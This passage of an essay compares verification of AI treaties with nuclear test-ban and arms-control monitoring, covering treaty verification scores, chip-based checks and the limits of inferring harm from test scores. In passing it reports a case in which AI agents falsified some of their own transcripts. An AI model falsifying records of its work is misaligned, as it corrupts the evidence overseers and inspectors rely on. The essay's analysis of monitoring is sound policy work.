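The premise that nobody can supply the missing conditions is the hardest to defend, because it is a prediction about all future research and diplomacy. Seismologists also lacked such conditions in the early 1960s. They had no worldwide network and few calibrated test sites, and shear waves from explosions contradicted their theory.

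Governments can make the source of a signal more independent by granting inspectors access. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the strength of verification in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, using factors such as how much inspectors may see and whether inspections are automatic. The 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons scored highest, at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed verification system, scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons tended to score higher, and Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict checks because each had the motive and the power to demand them of the other.

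The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, and their online tool lets users change the weights and reorder the treaties. Biological weapons are clearly dangerous, so the contrast between the two treaties still suggests that the independence of AI records depends partly on what states are willing to allow. Two countries with comparable AI industries might open their data centres to each other, as the superpowers opened their missile bases, although Wan and colleagues think deep access would be harder to justify for AI.

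Baker is more optimistic, concluding that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties through chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have overcome. The preparations include ways to check chips without exposing a company's secrets, and a limited first system that states could expand later. The IAEA also started small, inspecting research reactors before it inspected all of a state's nuclear facilities. Baker's conclusion covers rules on large training runs and does not show that inspectors could judge whether a model is dangerous.

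To infer harm from test scores, analysts would need a fixed target and a causal law, and here the prediction that they will always fail is more plausible. A model's danger depends partly on the world outside it, whereas a kiloton releases the same energy however well a city has prepared. If software companies repair the flaws that a model can exploit, the model becomes less dangerous without any change to its internal numbers. If hospitals connect more equipment to the internet, it becomes more dangerous. A law linking test scores to harm would have to include the state of everyone's defences, which changes continually.

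States could fix the target by definition, for example by forbidding any model that breaks into a specified set of computers. The rule would be clear, but it would track real danger less closely each year. States could revise the set regularly, but each revision would reopen the negotiation. Nobody has proved that a better solution is impossible, so the premise is unproven for the causal law and the target. It is probably false for the source and the agreed rule.

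### In kind, in degree or only on some questions

If the argument fully succeeded, AI monitoring would differ in kind from test-ban monitoring. A seismologist asks whether a physical event took place, which more data can settle. An AI evaluator often asks what people might do with a model, and more data cannot always answer that question. This is the most persuasive point for a difference in kind, and dual-use models are the clearest example.

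AI monitoring and nuclear monitoring both involve questions about physical events and questions about what people will do. Whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations is a question about a physical event. Whether a country intends to use its enriched uranium for bombs is a question about what people will do, and the IAEA has found ways to work around it. The two kinds of question differ sharply, but the fields differ only in that AI monitoring has more of the difficult kind.

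The difference between test-ban monitoring and AI monitoring could instead be one of degree. The test ban's screening formula is empirical, its error allowance involves judgment, and it had to change after it nearly excluded a real test. AI evaluators face worse versions of the same problems and might overcome some of them, as seismologists did. This view fits the evidence on reliability, which shared tasks and a common baseline already improve. It fits less well for questions that testing can't settle, such as how two governments should weigh a false alarm against a missed danger.

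The evidence favours a third possibility over the other two, that rivals can read AI signals neutrally only at the early steps, when they record a signal and infer an event from it. With access to the site and the right meters, rival analysts could agree that a large training run took place and roughly how large it was. OpenAI and METR agreed on how a complicated attack unfolded but disagreed about the motive.

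The order of the steps is only a rough guide to how neutrally each can be read, though. Recording a signal comes first, yet even that step was not secure in the Hugging Face case, where agents falsified some of the transcripts. Judging compliance is a late step, but it would be almost as easy as reading a meter if the rule only limited the size of training runs. At any step, a neutral reading is most likely when the question has a physical answer and the monitored party cannot alter the evidence.

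Test scores fall in between. If states agreed on a protocol and ran the tests themselves, they could probably agree on a model's score and on a narrow conclusion, such as that the model broke into 12 of 20 specified systems. They would probably disagree about how much harm the model could do to systems outside the test, because each would have to rely on its own assumptions about attackers, defenders and the other side's intentions.
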